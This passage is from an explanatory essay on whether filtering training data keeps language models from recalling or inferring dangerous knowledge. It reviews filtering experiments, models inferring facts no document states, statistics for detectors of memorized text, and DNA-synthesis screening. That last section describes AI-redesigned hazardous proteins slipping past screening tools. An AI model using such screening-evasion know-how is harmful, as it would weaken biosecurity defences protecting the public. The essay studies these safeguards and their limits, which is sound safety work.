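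The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test. None had the training that teaches current models to reason at length before answering. A model that can reason for several pages might work out much more from the same background knowledge.

Filtering training data controls only what a model can recall. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

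### Whether larger models fill the gaps

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering training data matters more as models grow. It might be expected to matter less if larger models are better at working out missing information. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing only the medical words and phrases from documents, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with little loss in other subjects. An unfiltered model needed only about one 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered one, and the gap was smaller for smaller models.

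This is encouraging for filtering, but it doesn't show that larger models derive less. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones, and some of that improvement could come from inference.

A right answer after filtering could also come from scraps that the filter missed, so it doesn't prove that the model worked the answer out. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases in English documents. Liu and colleagues' work raises the same problem, because they found near-duplicates after deleting passages from their training data.

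In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of different sizes. On one prediction task, making the filtered models larger improved their results on viral proteins 36% as much as it did for unfiltered models (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins. So the filtered models learned something about viral proteins from the remaining data, but apparently less than half of what the unfiltered models learned. The researchers trained only one model of each kind.

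When they removed only some families of viral proteins, performance fell mainly on those families. The models seem to have needed examples from a family to do well on it. However, these models can't read a textbook or write out an argument, so these results are weak evidence about what a chatbot could derive.

Filtering training data appears to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adds that researchers don't fully understand how training data produce abilities. Filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably prevent a model from being abusive, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because abuse requires no precise knowledge. They suggest filtering has more effect on a particular scientific fact because it may appear in only a few documents.

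Someone can also train a released model further to teach it what the filter removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this harder by actively suppressing medical knowledge during the original training. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. This measures how hard the model is to teach later, not whether it could work out the facts unaided.

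Some current precautions mainly target recitation. Beam's developers removed duplicates and near-duplicates from its training data to reduce memorization (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They also filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and they plan more specific filters for individual harms. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to recite a passage, but the model may still learn the information from one remaining copy.

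### Piecing together what no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could learn a fact that its training data only implied. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between an unknown place called "City 50337" and real cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance fits a circle of possible locations, but several distances together identified the place as Paris.

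No training example gave City 50337's real name. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and name food that people eat there, even with none of the distances in the prompt. The researchers also checked how often it gave the same answers about the other unknown cities. It gave them more often for the right city, so it wasn't just naming famous cities. Other models in the study learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, or worked out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

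Linking "City 50337" to Paris is much cleaner evidence of derivation than a right answer after filtering. The researchers had invented the name, so no document could have connected it to Paris. The model still drew on what it had already learned about Paris, but it had to infer the link.

If harmless documents imply a dangerous fact in the same way, removing every document that states it won't be enough. But each city had about 5,000 training examples, all designed to point to one answer. Clues in ordinary text are likely to be fewer and mixed with errors. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability to make such inferences unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and leave open whether it matters in practice. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested, and both are now far behind the best models.

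*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several later results of this kind. For example, models trained on insecure code could describe the code they write as insecure, and models trained to give 19th-century bird names behaved as if it were the 19th century. These results show that models learn more than their training examples state, but none tests whether a model can reconstruct a dangerous fact that a filter removed.

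### Screening DNA orders by resemblance

Companies that make DNA to order already use similarity to screen for dangerous sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual method, which compares each order with a database and flags it if the closest match is a known sequence of concern. This can flag harmless DNA from a regulated organism and miss a hazard that doesn't resemble any known one.

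False positives can be common. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) cites a test of a standard similarity tool in which about 34% of the results wrongly indicated a sequence of concern. The researchers who ran that test withheld the cases the tool missed, because publishing them could help someone evade screening.

AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve what it does, much as a paraphrase changes a sentence's words while preserving its meaning. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software recognized redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, and thousands went undetected. Jacob Beal, a co-author whose team makes one of the screening tools, told MIT's student newspaper,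 The Tech (2025), that his tool had caught almost none of them.

The companies then updated their software, and detection of the most dangerous sequences rose to 97%, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. That figure covers only the redesigned proteins more likely to keep working like the original, as *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary by one of the study's authors, explains. The redesigned proteins were computer predictions, so the 3% that escaped detection may not work.

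A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested the updated tools under harder conditions and found that they mostly still performed well. One produced many false positives until its maker supplied a different version. All the tools flagged fewer sequences as the sequences' resemblance to known hazards fell. The study also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be able to produce working proteins that escape the updated screening.

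Every redesigned protein in these experiments was derived from a known one, yet the original software often failed to detect the connection. Low similarity is therefore poor evidence of independence. Better similarity measures can detect much of what older ones miss, as the software updates showed, but only if some resemblance remains.

Screening DNA orders is easier than detecting recalled text because it only requires recognizing that an order is dangerous, not determining how somebody came up with it.

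### Why dangerous text is hard to judge

Instructions for changing a car tyre are a harmless example. Almost any competent manual will say to loosen the wheel nuts before jacking up the car, because the wheel may spin once it is off the ground. The standard part names and the order of the steps will be much the same in every manual. A model that produces this advice could have memorized one manual, learned the procedure from dozens, or derived the order independently.

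Accurate technical descriptions of dangerous subjects often have to use the same wording, so standard names and correct quantities are weak evidence of copying. An unnecessary step or an unusual mistake found in only one source is stronger evidence.

A model could recall a dangerous procedure and describe it in new words, and a detector that looks for long runs of matching text would miss it. For example, "With the tyre still on the ground, slacken the bolts" shares hardly any wording with the usual instruction for changing a wheel but is just as useful.

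Matched controls, such as a later thriller by the same author, could correct for forced wording, but suitable ones are scarce for dangerous technical documents. Researchers would need similar documents that the model certainly hasn't seen. Few people publish such text, and writing more of it would create the hazard researchers want to prevent. Ordinary laboratory manuals are easier to find, but their wording may be harder to predict, which would cause false positives.

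Researchers who have suitable material have good reason not to share it. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, withheld their filtered training data. This makes it harder for others to check how often a detector errs. Medical text is a practical substitute, but error rates measured on it might not hold for text about weapons.

None of these studies reports error rates for a detector of memorized dangerous text. The 98% detection rate in *Deep Ignorance* is for finding documents on a topic, which is a much easier task.

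### When recalled passages are rare

Even a very accurate detector would have trouble if recalled dangerous passages were rare. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 100 of which contain such a passage. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce

100 × 0.90 = 90 true flags

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false flags

Only about 8% of the flags would be right, and the detector would miss ten recalled passages. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a passage was recalled by 900, but those odds start at about 1 to 10,000.

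Experts could still use the flags to narrow their review from a million outputs to about 1,090. But the flags would be poor evidence that a model had memorized 1,090 dangerous passages.

Checking only outputs on dangerous subjects would help if the detector remained accurate on them. Suppose there are 10,000 such outputs, including all 100 recalled passages.

| Outputs checked | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
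|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 on dangerous subjects | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 on dangerous subjects | 2% | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The last row may be more realistic than the one above it, because technical text leaves fewer ways to word something, which makes false matches more likely. An error rate measured on ordinary conversations could therefore be far too low for the outputs that matter most.

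A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes. If two detectors had the rates in the first row and erred independently, requiring both to flag an output would leave 81 true flags and about one false one. But if the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both misclassified standard terminology as copying, about 500 false flags would remain and only 14% of flags would be correct.

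For about half of a single detector's flags to be correct across all million outputs, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. Cooper and colleagues' conformal test needs at least 11,000 controls to establish a rate that low, and even a few hundred unseen passages that resemble dangerous technical text would be hard to collect.
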